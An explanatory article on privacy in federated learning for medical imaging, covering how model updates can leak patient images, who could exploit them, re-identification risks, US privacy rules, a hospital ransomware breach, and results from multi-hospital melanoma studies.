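# Privacy in diagnostic AI trained across hospitals: how patient images can be recovered and protected

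## How hospitals train a diagnostic model together

A diagnostic AI model takes a medical image, such as an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on images that doctors have already labelled, often many thousands of them. Because these images are health records, privacy rules usually keep them inside the hospital that made them. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own images and shares only model updates. After training on its own data, a hospital sends an update that is either a gradient (the list of numbers giving how each model weight should change to reduce the error on those images) or the resulting change in the weights themselves.

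The term "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, who were thinking of phones rather than hospitals. They argued that an update will generally contain much less information than the data used to compute it, but acknowledged in a footnote that attacks on updates were still possible. Much of the later research on privacy in federated learning concerns these attacks.

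Hospitals want to train models together because most have too few images alone. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but only about a tenth were in California, the state with the most (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital with enough patients to build an accurate model. The traditional solution is to copy all the data to one place, but this requires many legal agreements, makes one party pay for all the storage and computing, and means that a single breach could expose everything.

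Children make up only about 1% of public medical image data, according to idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a German press release on a model that locates breathing tubes in chest X-rays. The researchers had almost 3,000 X-rays from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries, or roughly 100 per unit, and trained the model step by step on each hospital's images without moving them. A model trained on adults misjudged the tube's position in newborns by 4.30 cm on average, compared with 0.67 cm for the fully trained model. The comparison shows the benefit of training on newborn images, but not whether pooling the X-rays in one place would have worked better.

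### A round of training

Federated learning proceeds in rounds. With a central server, a round runs as follows, in the account that the European and Spanish data protection authorities give in the European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025):

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights, or the change in them.
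4. The server combines what it receives into one model.
5. The server sends the combined model out again, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

The usual way of combining is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. If hospital *k* has $n_k$ training images, all *K* hospitals together have $n$, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that hospital *k* sends back in round *t*, then the new shared model is

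$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

A hospital with twice as many images counts twice as much. *FLamby* (2022), a collection of medical datasets for testing federated learning, includes a dataset of 23,247 dermoscopic images, which are magnified close-ups of skin lesions. *FLamby* divides these images into six sites, counting three imaging devices at the Medical University of Vienna as separate sites because their pictures differ.

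| Site | Training images | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital Clínic de Barcelona | 9,930 | 53.4% |
| Vienna, MoleMax HD | 3,163 | 17.0% |
| Vienna, DermLite FOTO | 2,691 | 14.5% |
| Skin cancer practice, Queensland | 1,807 | 9.7% |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | 655 | 3.5% |
| Vienna, Heine Dermaphot | 351 | 1.9% |

If local training in Barcelona raises one weight by 0.10, the smallest Vienna site lowers it by 0.10, and the other four sites leave it alone, the shared weight goes up by 0.0515, almost as if the small site had not taken part. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) also warns that, for brain recordings, weighting by size can bias the shared model toward the dominant hospitals. The review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that federated averaging remains the baseline in biomedical work but performs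 worse when the sites' data differ in kind.

The amount of training a hospital does between rounds also affects accuracy and privacy. Each hospital processes its images in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one. With batches of 64 and a single pass through the data, Barcelona adjusts the weights 156 times per round for its 9,930 images, while the smallest Vienna site adjusts them six times for its 351. The small site's update therefore combines information from far fewer images.

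### Why an update can contain an image

The leak is easiest to see in a fully connected layer, the simplest building block of a neural network, in which every neuron receives every input number. For an image with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, neuron *i* computes

$$z_i = W_{i1}x_1 + W_{i2}x_2 + \dots + W_{id}x_d + b_i$$

where the *W*s are the neuron's weights and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. Training measures the model's error on the image as a single number, the loss *L*, and works out how *L* would respond to a small change in each weight and each bias. Raising $W_{il}$ by a tiny amount raises $z_i$ by $x_l$ times that amount. Raising the bias raises $z_i$ one for one. So the chain rule of calculus gives

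$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{il}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Divide the left equation by the right one and the unknown factor $\partial L/\partial z_i$ cancels:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial W_{il}}{\partial L/\partial b_i} = x_l$$

Dividing one row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient by the matching bias gradient gives the layer's input. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) sets out the only condition, which is that the bias gradient is not zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works regardless of the rest of the network's architecture.

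If an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), and a neuron that takes them as input has a bias gradient of −0.4, the neuron's weight gradients are −0.4 times each pixel, or (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20). The hospital sends all four gradients, and anyone who receives them can recover the pixels exactly by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. The same method works if the hospital sends new weights instead of gradients after a single training step. At a step size of 0.1, the weights change by 0.008, 0.028 and 0.020 and the bias by 0.04, which gives the same quotients.

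Hospitals usually train on batches of images, though. Both gradients are then sums over the batch, so dividing them gives a weighted average of the images, as the derivation in *ARES* (2026) shows. For example, adding a second image, (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), with a bias gradient of −0.1 for this neuron brings the sums to (−0.17, −0.29, −0.23) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing gives (0.34, 0.58, 0.46), which is four fifths of the first image plus one fifth of the second. If the second image's bias gradient were +0.3 instead, dividing would give (−1.9, 2.5, 1.1), which is not a valid image because pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

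This mixing does not always protect the images. Many networks use neurons that switch off when $z_i$ is negative, and an image that switches a neuron off adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) includes this condition in its account of exact recovery. If only the first of the two images switches the neuron on, the quotient is again (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), so that image is recovered exactly. The same thing happens in a larger batch whenever only one image switches a neuron on, and a server can cause this deliberately by altering the model.

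Most image classifiers, however, start with convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture, so the simple division, which needs each weight to apply to only one input, doesn't work on them. The fully connected layer usually comes last. In FLamby's skin-lesion model, it turns 1,280 features, numbers that summarise the picture, into scores for eight diagnoses. Division there recovers only the features. To recover the pixels, an attacker has to search for an image whose gradient matches the observed one. This is called gradient inversion, and Wang, Gan and colleagues use it in *GradInvDiff*.

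Such a search can use the millions of numbers in a modern classifier's gradient to recover the 150,528 numbers that make up a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Geiping and colleagues recovered a few recognisable pictures even from the averaged gradient of 100 small photographs, although most of the 100 were unrecognisable. The two data protection authorities consider that reconstruction, meaning rebuilding a training image from an update or a finished model, works only for a fraction of the training data and may not be possible in most cases. These views are compatible, because Geiping's team showed that averaging does not guarantee protection, while the authorities were estimating how often reconstruction succeeds.

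### Who could look

An update is dangerous only to the extent that an attacker can study it. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises assessing the risk that an attacker could observe gradients, the model's changes over time or a single participant's update, or could manipulate the model. Which of these is possible depends on the attacker's position in the system. In their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Kairouz and colleagues treat the server, the participants and the users of the finished model separately. Someone intercepting the communications is a fourth possible attacker.

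- The server receives every hospital's update in every round. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and studies what arrives. A malicious server also changes the model or the protocol in order to extract data. Either label covers whoever controls the machine, including someone who has broken into it.
- Another hospital receives the shared model each round and never sees the others' updates directly. It can still subtract its own contribution from the average, which leaves the combined contribution of everyone else. In a federation of only two hospitals, "everyone else" is one hospital. Hospital A, knowing both sites' image counts, can calculate hospital B's weights exactly, as $(n\,w_{t+1} - n_A w^A_{t+1})/n_B$.
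- An eavesdropper intercepts traffic between a hospital and the server. Ordinary encryption of the connection should shut this person out. Without it, the eavesdropper holds what the server holds for that hospital: a single site's update, unmixed with anyone else's.
- A user of the finished model sees no updates at all. Some users can only submit images and read the answers, while others have the model file with all its weights. Either may attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data.

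A hospital can trust the server but worry about what the finished model reveals, or the reverse, and the defences differ in which of these risks they address. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates. It does not limit what the sum reveals, so it cannot protect the two hospitals above from each other. Differential privacy, which uses clipping and noise during training to put a proven limit on one record's effect on the result, also protects the finished model but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

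### Measuring the diagnosis and the leak

Two measures of a diagnostic model's performance are sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model clears. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas, and the model flags 45 of the melanomas and 190 of the harmless lesions. Its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%, and its specificity is 760/950, or 80%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide here, because a model that called every lesion harmless would classify 95% of them correctly, compared with 80.5% for this model, but would miss every melanoma.

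Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold score at which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4 and three moles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

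With more than two diagnoses, researchers often use balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across classes. FLamby's skin-lesion task has eight classes. The most common covers 49% of the images and the rarest less than 1%. A model that always chose the most common class would be right 49% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 12.5%, the same as guessing at random. A defence that left a model unable to recognise a rare cancer would barely change its plain accuracy but would clearly lower its balanced accuracy.

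For the quality of a reconstruction, researchers compare the rebuilt image with the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the two images. With MAX as the largest possible pixel value, the formula, as given for example in *A 3D reconstruction based on an unsupervised domain adaptive for binocular endoscopy*, is

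$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the reconstruction is closer to the original. The root-mean-square pixel error, an average that gives large errors more weight, is $10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$ as a fraction of the full intensity range. At 20.7 dB the error is 0.092, or about 9% of the range, which is 24 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At 12.9 dB it is about 0.23, or 58 steps. For comparison, if an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a flat rectangle in the image's average shade scores 14 dB. A reconstruction of that image at 12.9 dB would therefore have a larger pixel error than the blank rectangle.

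The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images' mean brightness, their contrast, and how closely their pixel values vary together, then multiplies the three results. Identical images score 1. SSIM is meant to reflect what people notice better than a pixel-by-pixel error does.

Neither PSNR nor SSIM is enough to determine whether a patient's privacy is intact. Both work well for many everyday photographs, but they were not designed or properly tested for medical images, and *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* collects cases from MRI, CT, X-ray and pathology in which they are misleading. Geiping and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary photographs. Their reconstructions from a trained network had an average PSNR of 13.95 dB, compared with 19.83 dB for those from an untrained network, yet the trained network's looked better.

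## What a recovered skin-lesion image reveals

How much a recovered image exposes a patient depends on what the original showed. Besides dermoscopic close-ups, skin clinics produce two other main kinds of image. Clinical photographs come from an ordinary camera and can show a whole arm, back or face. Whole-slide images are scans of tissue from a lesion that a doctor has cut out and a laboratory has sliced, stained and mounted on glass. They are detailed enough to show individual cells.

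An attacker who inverts a gradient recovers the image as the model received it, which is usually a shrunken copy. A network that takes 224 by 224 pixels receives about a tenth of the pixels in an 800 by 600 photograph. File names, dates and camera details normally don't enter the network, so the attacker does not recover them. The attacker may recover the diagnosis, however, because the model learns from it as the image's label. *Privacy Risks Analysis and Mitigation in Federated Learning for Medical Images* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2023) describes an attack on skin cancer images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, that searched for the image and its label together.

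### What each kind of image shows

HAM10000 is a widely used public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, gathered them in Vienna and Queensland. The images make up four of the six sites in FLamby's skin-lesion task. The source files also contained wider clinical photographs, so the researchers trained a network to separate the two kinds and removed by hand the clinical photographs it missed. They also discarded any image that showed clothing, jewellery or a tattoo.

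Someone who recovered a close-up like this without its label could get a likely diagnosis from a dermatologist or a classifier, though not always a certain one. Some benign growths look so much like melanoma that doctors often biopsy them. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for 53% of the HAM10000 images. For the rest, the team relied on follow-up visits, a microscope that images living skin, or two experts independently agreeing that a lesion was clearly harmless.

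The same close-up shows much less about the person. The skin around the lesion gives some idea of skin tone, but Tschandl and colleagues brightened underexposed images and corrected yellow and green tints, so the shade on screen may differ from the patient's own. Many Queensland patients have flat brown spots and widened blood vessels near the lesion after years of strong sun, which suggest an older patient but not a specific age. A stranger could not identify the patient from a single mole and the skin around it.

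Clinical photographs show more. For *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024), Ward, Li and colleagues collected 10,408 of them from people in the United States who had searched online for skin problems and agreed to publication. The team asked for a close-up, a shot from an angle, and one from far enough away to show the whole affected body part. Trained staff then redacted faces, tattoos and landmarks. An unredacted wide shot can identify the patient and gives a rough idea of age. Cropping out the face may not be enough. *Data After Death*, a paper on the records of burn patients, warns that partial facial contours and ears may still re-identify someone. A photograph of an intimate body part may contain no identifying feature and still cause great distress if someone can attach a name to it.

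Even a photograph showing a wider area of skin may not be enough for a diagnosis. Three dermatologists who also had ten pieces of information from the contributor, such as age and symptoms, could suggest diagnoses for 93% of images. One dermatologist without that information could do so for 59%. The number of doctors and the amount of information both differed, but the comparison shows that many skin photographs are hard to interpret alone. Estimates of skin tone were also approximate. Dermatologists estimated from the photographs how easily each person's skin burns or tans, and for many images their estimate differed from the contributor's own answer. Raters in the United States and India also assigned different shades to the same pictures.

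Whole-slide images usually give the most reliable diagnosis and show very little else about the patient. The stains hide the skin's natural colour, although pigment in the cells may hint at skin tone and sun damage in the deeper layers may hint at age. Most identifying details are stored alongside the tissue image in the file. Scanners often include a picture of the slide's label, and *Anonymization of Whole Slide Images in Histopathology for Research and Education* (2022) notes that deleting the link to that picture hides it from viewing software but leaves it in the file. Even without a case number, the tissue image, scan date and scanner's serial number can together allow someone with access to the hospital's records to re-identify the patient. An image reconstructed from a model update would include neither the label nor the date, and would usually show only a small tile of tissue, because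 whole slides are too large for most networks to process at once.

### Putting a name to a close-up

People often regard skin images as especially sensitive because they show the disease, and because moles, scars and birthmarks are distinctive. Das and colleagues list stigma, discrimination and the loss of a job or insurance among the harms of leaked medical data. All of these require someone to know whose data it is, so how sensitive a skin image is depends largely on how easily an attacker could identify the patient.

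Suppose an attacker recovers a close-up of a mole and finds the same picture in the HAM10000 dataset. According to *Enhanced skin cancer diagnosis*, the dataset's metadata gives the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location, and how doctors reached the diagnosis. Images of the same lesion also share an identifier, so the attacker could find other views of it. The attacker might learn that the mole was on the back of a 45-year-old woman, but not her name.

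Unusual combinations of details are riskier. HAM10000 has only 115 images of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, so a particular age, sex and body site may occur just once among them. Many people outside the dataset would fit the same description, which limits the risk, but an attacker who already knew that a certain person was in the dataset could identify their image much more easily. Ward and colleagues guarded against this by grouping ages into ten-year bands and by masking or merging details that fewer than ten contributors shared.

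Large public collections are good evidence that a single close-up carries little risk. The ISIC archive, which also hosts HAM10000 and its metadata, already held 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018, under terms that let anyone reuse them for any purpose. Ethics committees in Vienna and Queensland approved the work on HAM10000. Its creators reviewed every image by hand and removed the camera data from the files, and they regard the dataset as "anonymized to the best of our knowledge". A hospital's private training set may not have had such a review, so its images are not necessarily as safe.

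To identify the patient, the attacker usually needs a second copy of the picture, or another picture of the same skin, with a name attached. The patient might have posted one on social media. Ward and colleagues advised contributors not to post their pictures elsewhere, and used a reverse web search to exclude any with near-identical public copies. A hospital that has treated the same person might also have one. Vienna's follow-up programme, for example, photographs the moles of high-risk patients every 6 to 12 months. If one of those patients also attended another hospital in the federation, that hospital would have named pictures to compare with a reconstruction.

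Software can already make such comparisons for other parts of the body. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. It achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 0.994.

More recent studies use foundation models, which are large models trained on many images and then adapted to different tasks. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* describes a 2025 study of models trained on retinal images. Researchers could use the features these models extracted to predict demographic attributes with up to 94% accuracy. The study also found that the models could enable someone to re-identify patients from their images. The 94% figure is not a re-identification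 rate, and many people share the same age, sex or ethnicity.

In a March 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Rui Santos and colleagues argued that linking an image to a person is unlikely without deliberate intent and a lot of additional data. They also accepted that the risk remains and that rules may lag behind the technology. In *Revealing Eye-dentity* (2026), Seibel, Brügge and colleagues trained a small classifier on foundation-model features of cross-sectional retinal scans to re-identify people, including across different scanning devices.

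According to *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026), a malicious user would need a second database of retinal images linked to names. Such databases mostly exist inside clinical institutions, where privacy laws prevent public sharing. This is reassuring about outsiders, but less so about the members of a federation, which are themselves clinical institutions with named images.

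The foundation-model studies used features, which an attacker can sometimes recover from the last layer's gradients even when the pixels can't be recovered. If skin features were as distinctive as retinal ones, an attacker could match a patient without rebuilding any picture. The studies don't test this because they concern eyes. Moles may be harder to match, since they can grow and change, and a close-up shows only one of them. A photograph of a whole back, with dozens of moles in a fixed arrangement, would probably be much easier to match.

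### Photographs under US health privacy rules

In the United States, the main rules on sharing medical images come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), while hospitals in the European Union answer to its General Data Protection Regulation. HIPAA's Privacy Rule stops protecting health information once a hospital has de-identified it. The regulation, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two methods:

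- Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, medical record numbers, dates more precise than the year, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and "full face photographic images and any comparable images". It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
- Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical expertise concludes that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, and documents why. The expert must take into account other information that is reasonably available to the recipient.

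The regulation does not define "comparable image". A close-up of a mole on someone's back is clearly not one, and a US hospital could release it with metadata like HAM10000's if it grouped together all patients aged 90 or over. A photograph of half a face is harder to classify. A tattooed forearm is not comparable to a face, but the last item on the list covers any other unique identifying characteristic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) interprets this as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification, which would include a sufficiently unusual tattoo or scar.

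The rules are looser for a "limited data set", which a hospital may share for research, public health or its own operations. The hospital must still remove full-face and comparable images, but the list of identifiers to remove has no catch-all item for unique characteristics, so a photograph of a distinctive tattoo could stay in. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

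Both de-identification methods leave some risk, which HHS describes as very small. HHS does not treat a hospital's awareness of re-identification research, such as the chest X-ray study, as actual knowledge that a recipient will use those methods. A hospital does have actual knowledge if the recipient has told it about a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

Model updates do not fit easily into the Safe Harbor list. HHS does not allow a hospital to release parts or derivatives of a listed identifier, such as a patient's initials. A gradient computed from a full-face photograph is arguably a derivative of that photograph, but it is unclear whether the rule extends that far. Expert determination seems better suited to updates, because the expert has to consider who will receive them and what those recipients already have. In a federation, the expert would have to assess the server's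 operator and possibly the other hospitals.

### The theft at Lehigh Valley Health Network

In a 2023 case in Pennsylvania, hackers published clinical photographs they had stolen from a health system's computers. The photographs were not reconstructed, and the theft had nothing to do with training an AI model.

On February 6, 2023, Lehigh Valley Health Network detected unauthorised activity in its computer systems. The attack affected a system that held patient images for radiation treatment at Delta Medix, a Scranton practice the network had bought the year before. The attackers, a ransomware gang called BlackCat that is associated with Russia, demanded more than $5 million and may have stolen sensitive photographs of as many as 2,760 patients, according to WHYY's *Cybercriminals stole sensitive photos of nearly 3K patients in LVHN data breach*. The network refused to pay.

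BlackCat began publishing the files in early March. The first batch included three screenshots of cancer patients receiving radiation treatment and seven documents with patient information (WDIY's *Ransomware Group Leak LVHN Patient Photos, Information Online After Cyberattack*, 2023). It later published much more, and nude photographs of over 600 patients appeared online, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lehigh Valley Health Network agrees to $65M settlement over ransomware attack*. Patrick Howard, the patients' lead lawyer, said that most of these were women shown topless, "with both their face exposed and their name in the files" (WHYY's *Patients at center of data breach case win $65M settlement*), so BlackCat did not need to match the pictures to anyone.

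In September 2024, Lehigh Valley Health Network agreed to pay $65 million to settle a class action, while still denying wrongdoing. CNN (2024) reported that the patients' lawyers called it the largest settlement of its kind per patient. A judge gave final approval on November 15, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge OKs $65M settlement over Lehigh Valley Health Network hack*.

The *Settlement Agreement and Release* covers about 135,000 people and divides the money according to what the hackers exposed. Everyone receives up to $50 and can claim for documented losses. People whose sensitive diagnoses or employment records appeared online share 2% of the fund and receive up to $1,000 each. People whose nude images appeared online share 80%. Insurance Journal (2024) reported a largest standard payment of $70,000 before the final approval, and WHYY reported $80,000 after it. The lead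 plaintiff was due to receive $125,000.

Under the settlement, a patient whose nude photograph appeared online could receive 70 to 80 times the maximum for a published diagnosis. The two sides negotiated the terms with the help of an independent mediator, who divided the fund, so the figures are not a court's measurement of harm. They do suggest that exposing the body together with a face and a name did more damage than disclosing the disease. Most dermoscopic close-ups contain no exposed body, face or name. A hospital that trains a model on clinical photographs takes a greater risk, because an accurate reconstruction could show the patient's face and body even without the file's name. Cropping or masking faces before training would reduce that risk, but tattoos and other distinctive marks could still identify patients.

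The agreement also requires the network to obtain informed consent before taking treatment photographs, require multi-factor login for access to patient images, and install a system that prevents anyone from copying sensitive data out. These measures protect the original files. Federated learning would not have prevented this theft, because it leaves those files on the health system's own computers, and BlackCat took the photographs from there.

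## The melanoma study at six German university hospitals

Hospitals have little reason to risk sharing model updates unless joint training gives them a better model than they could build alone. Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, tested joint training on melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths. Between April 2021 and February 2023, they collected slides of lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma at university hospitals in Berlin, Dresden, Erlangen, Munich, Regensburg and Würzburg. They analysed 1,025 slides from 923 patients; 388 slides showed invasive melanomas and 637 showed nevi (moles). They left out another 373 slides, some because of technical problems and others because they showed different skin cancers or tumours that had not yet grown beyond the skin's outer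 layer. The model therefore had to choose between only two diagnoses, which is easier than a pathologist's task.

The team cut the outer skin layer on each slide into tiles about a tenth of a millimetre wide. A small image classifier scored each tile, and the slide's score was the average of its tile scores. The researchers used 586 slides from five of the hospitals to train a federated model by weighted averaging, a centralised model on all the slides together, and an ensemble of five models, each trained separately by one hospital. The ensemble's score was the average of the five models' scores.

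They tested all three on 103 other lesions from the same five hospitals (the holdout set) and on 336 lesions from the sixth hospital, which had taken no part in training (the external set).

| Test set | Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout: 37 melanomas, 66 nevi | Federated | 0.858 | 59.5% | 94.0% |
| | Centralised | 0.902 | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| | Ensemble | 0.887 | 84.0% | 78.9% |
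| External: 142 melanomas, 194 nevi | Federated | 0.913 | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| | Centralised | 0.905 | 93.7% | 67.5% |
| | Ensemble | 0.923 | 95.8% | 57.2% |

### Where the federated model lost and where it held up

On the holdout set, the federated model had the lowest AUROC and missed about 15 of the 37 melanomas, compared with six for the centralised model. On the external set, the federated model's AUROC was slightly higher than the centralised model's. Haggenmüller and colleagues suggest that training stopped before the federated model had fully converged, so it did not fit the five hospitals' data closely. A looser fit would hurt performance on lesions from those hospitals but might help on slides from elsewhere. The sixth hospital's melanomas differed in subtype and stage, but the team did not test this explanation.

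The external result, a gap of 0.008 between the two models, is closer to a tie than a win. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant (P < .001), but they compared the models on 1,000 resamples of the same lesions, and with that many resamples even a tiny gap can look significant. Resampling also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the team trained the models again. Removing one hospital's slides from the centralised training data raised the AUROC on the holdout set from 0.902 to 0.914, a larger change than the external gap, so that gap means little.

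The better argument for collaborating comes from comparing the federated model with centralised models that lack one hospital's slides. The team trained five of these, leaving out a different hospital each time. On the external set, they had AUROCs between 0.830 and 0.894, all below the federated model's 0.913, and the model trained without the largest contributor did worst. On the holdout set, though, all five beat the federated model. If a large hospital would join only under federated learning, the resulting model could work better at new hospitals than one trained without it.

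The ensemble had a higher AUROC than the federated model on both test sets. Neither requires hospitals to pool their images. For the ensemble, each hospital would share a finished model once instead of an update every round, although that model could still reveal something about the hospital's patients. Haggenmüller and colleagues object that the decisions of five models are harder to explain than those of one.

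### How the study protected patients

The researchers describe federated learning as privacy-preserving, but they only simulated keeping data on site. They ran the whole federation on one computer, which held the images from all five training hospitals. The paper describes no other protection, such as secure aggregation, added noise or encryption of updates, and no attempt to reconstruct a tile or infer who was in the training data. Patients had given written consent.

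The study therefore provides evidence about diagnosis but not about leakage. The smallest hospital contributed slides from only 62 patients, and in a real federation its model updates would have been computed from that small group.

A later project did run federated training between real hospitals. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) connected university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to a server in Darmstadt. A relay outside the server's firewall forwarded the traffic, so no hospital had to open its own firewall. The models learned to outline tissue types on slides of breast and colorectal cancer. For colorectal cancer, the federated model scored 0.754 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' outlines, and a model trained on the pooled slides scored 0.719. This comparison used only 12 training cases.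 The researchers deliberately chose public slides, so no patient's privacy depended on the connection.

### Fed-ISIC2019 and the gain for small centres

The largest of the German hospitals was less than five times the size of the smallest. Fed-ISIC2019, the skin-lesion dataset in *FLamby*, is a harder test because its largest centre has 28 times as many images as its smallest. Its six centres hold 12,413, 3,954, 3,363, 2,259, 819 and 439 dermoscopic images, including those set aside for testing.

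Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew*, compared training alone with federated training at each centre. In the table, "plain averaging" means federated averaging followed by a last pass of training on the centre's own images. In the researchers' own method, "with private layers", each centre also trains a few layers that it never shares.

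| Centre | Melanoma share | Balanced accuracy alone | Plain averaging | With private layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 22.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Vienna, MoleMax HD | 0.6% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| Vienna, DermLite FOTO | 19.8% | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.4% |
| Queensland | 15.3% | 70.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 25.3% | 64.2% | 23.6% | 63.6% |
| Vienna, Heine Dermaphot | 16.5% | 35.7% | 55.6% | 62.6% |

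The smallest centre gained 20 points from plain averaging and 27 from the method with private layers, while Barcelona gained nothing. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (Tupper and Gagné, 2025) reports the same pattern with a different model. Barcelona did best when it trained alone, while the smallest centre's balanced accuracy was 35.6% alone, between 61.4% and 77.0% under seven federated methods, and 78.7% with pooled data.

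Small centres have more to gain because they see too few examples of rare diagnoses. The smallest centre has about three images of vascular lesions, which are growths of blood vessels, and Barcelona has about 110. Three images are too few for a model to learn much, but the shared weights let it learn from Barcelona's images as well. Barcelona already has enough images of most diagnoses, so the other centres add little. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports the same pattern outside dermatology, in clinical prediction, where 24 of 25 centres improved with federated training and those that had done worst alone benefited most.

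A centre's mix of diagnoses probably matters as well as its size. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the second-smallest centre, fell from 64.2% to 23.6% under plain averaging. Its images cover only three of the eight diagnoses, and it has little weight in the average, so the shared model probably learned distinctions that this centre doesn't need. The private layers recovered nearly all of the loss. However, they also required each centre to send 56,672 extra statistics about its image features every round, which gives a curious server operator more data to study.

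The smallest centre's gain should be read with caution, partly because its test set has only 88 images. If only one of them shows a vascular lesion, that image can change the balanced accuracy by about 17 points. The "centre" is also one of three cameras at the same Vienna clinic, which could combine its own images without joining a federation. Memorial Sloan Kettering is the only small independent hospital in the benchmark, and across both studies its best federated result was only about three points better than its result from training alone.

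### How AI now compares with dermatologists

The German study compared ways of training a model but did not compare the models with doctors. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with dermatologists on dermoscopic images by combining 11 studies that collected images and assessments during patients' care instead of using archived images. AI had an average sensitivity of 80.9% and specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists. The differences were not statistically significant.

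The AI systems varied widely around these averages, with sensitivity ranging from 16.4% to 100%. Three studies tested AI and dermatologists on the same lesions, and in all three the AI had higher specificity but similar or lower sensitivity. In one, the AI caught 81.6% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 88.9% of other lesions, while the dermatologists caught 84.2% and ruled it out in 72.1%. Dermatologists tend to order a biopsy when they are unsure, which catches more melanomas but leads to more unnecessary procedures. In the only study that measured both sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI, they reached 91.9% and 83.7%, which looks promising but is not enough to establish the benefit.

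Nine of the 11 studies included only lesions that doctors had picked out as suspicious, pigmented or mole-like, so the results may not hold for everyone who visits a clinic.

### What a small loss of accuracy means

Suppose doctors use a model on 10,000 suspicious lesions, of which 500 are melanomas. With a sensitivity of 90%, the model misses 50 melanomas. If the sensitivity falls to 87%, it misses 65, or 30% more. The noise that differential privacy adds could cause a drop of this size, as could a poorly matched federation.

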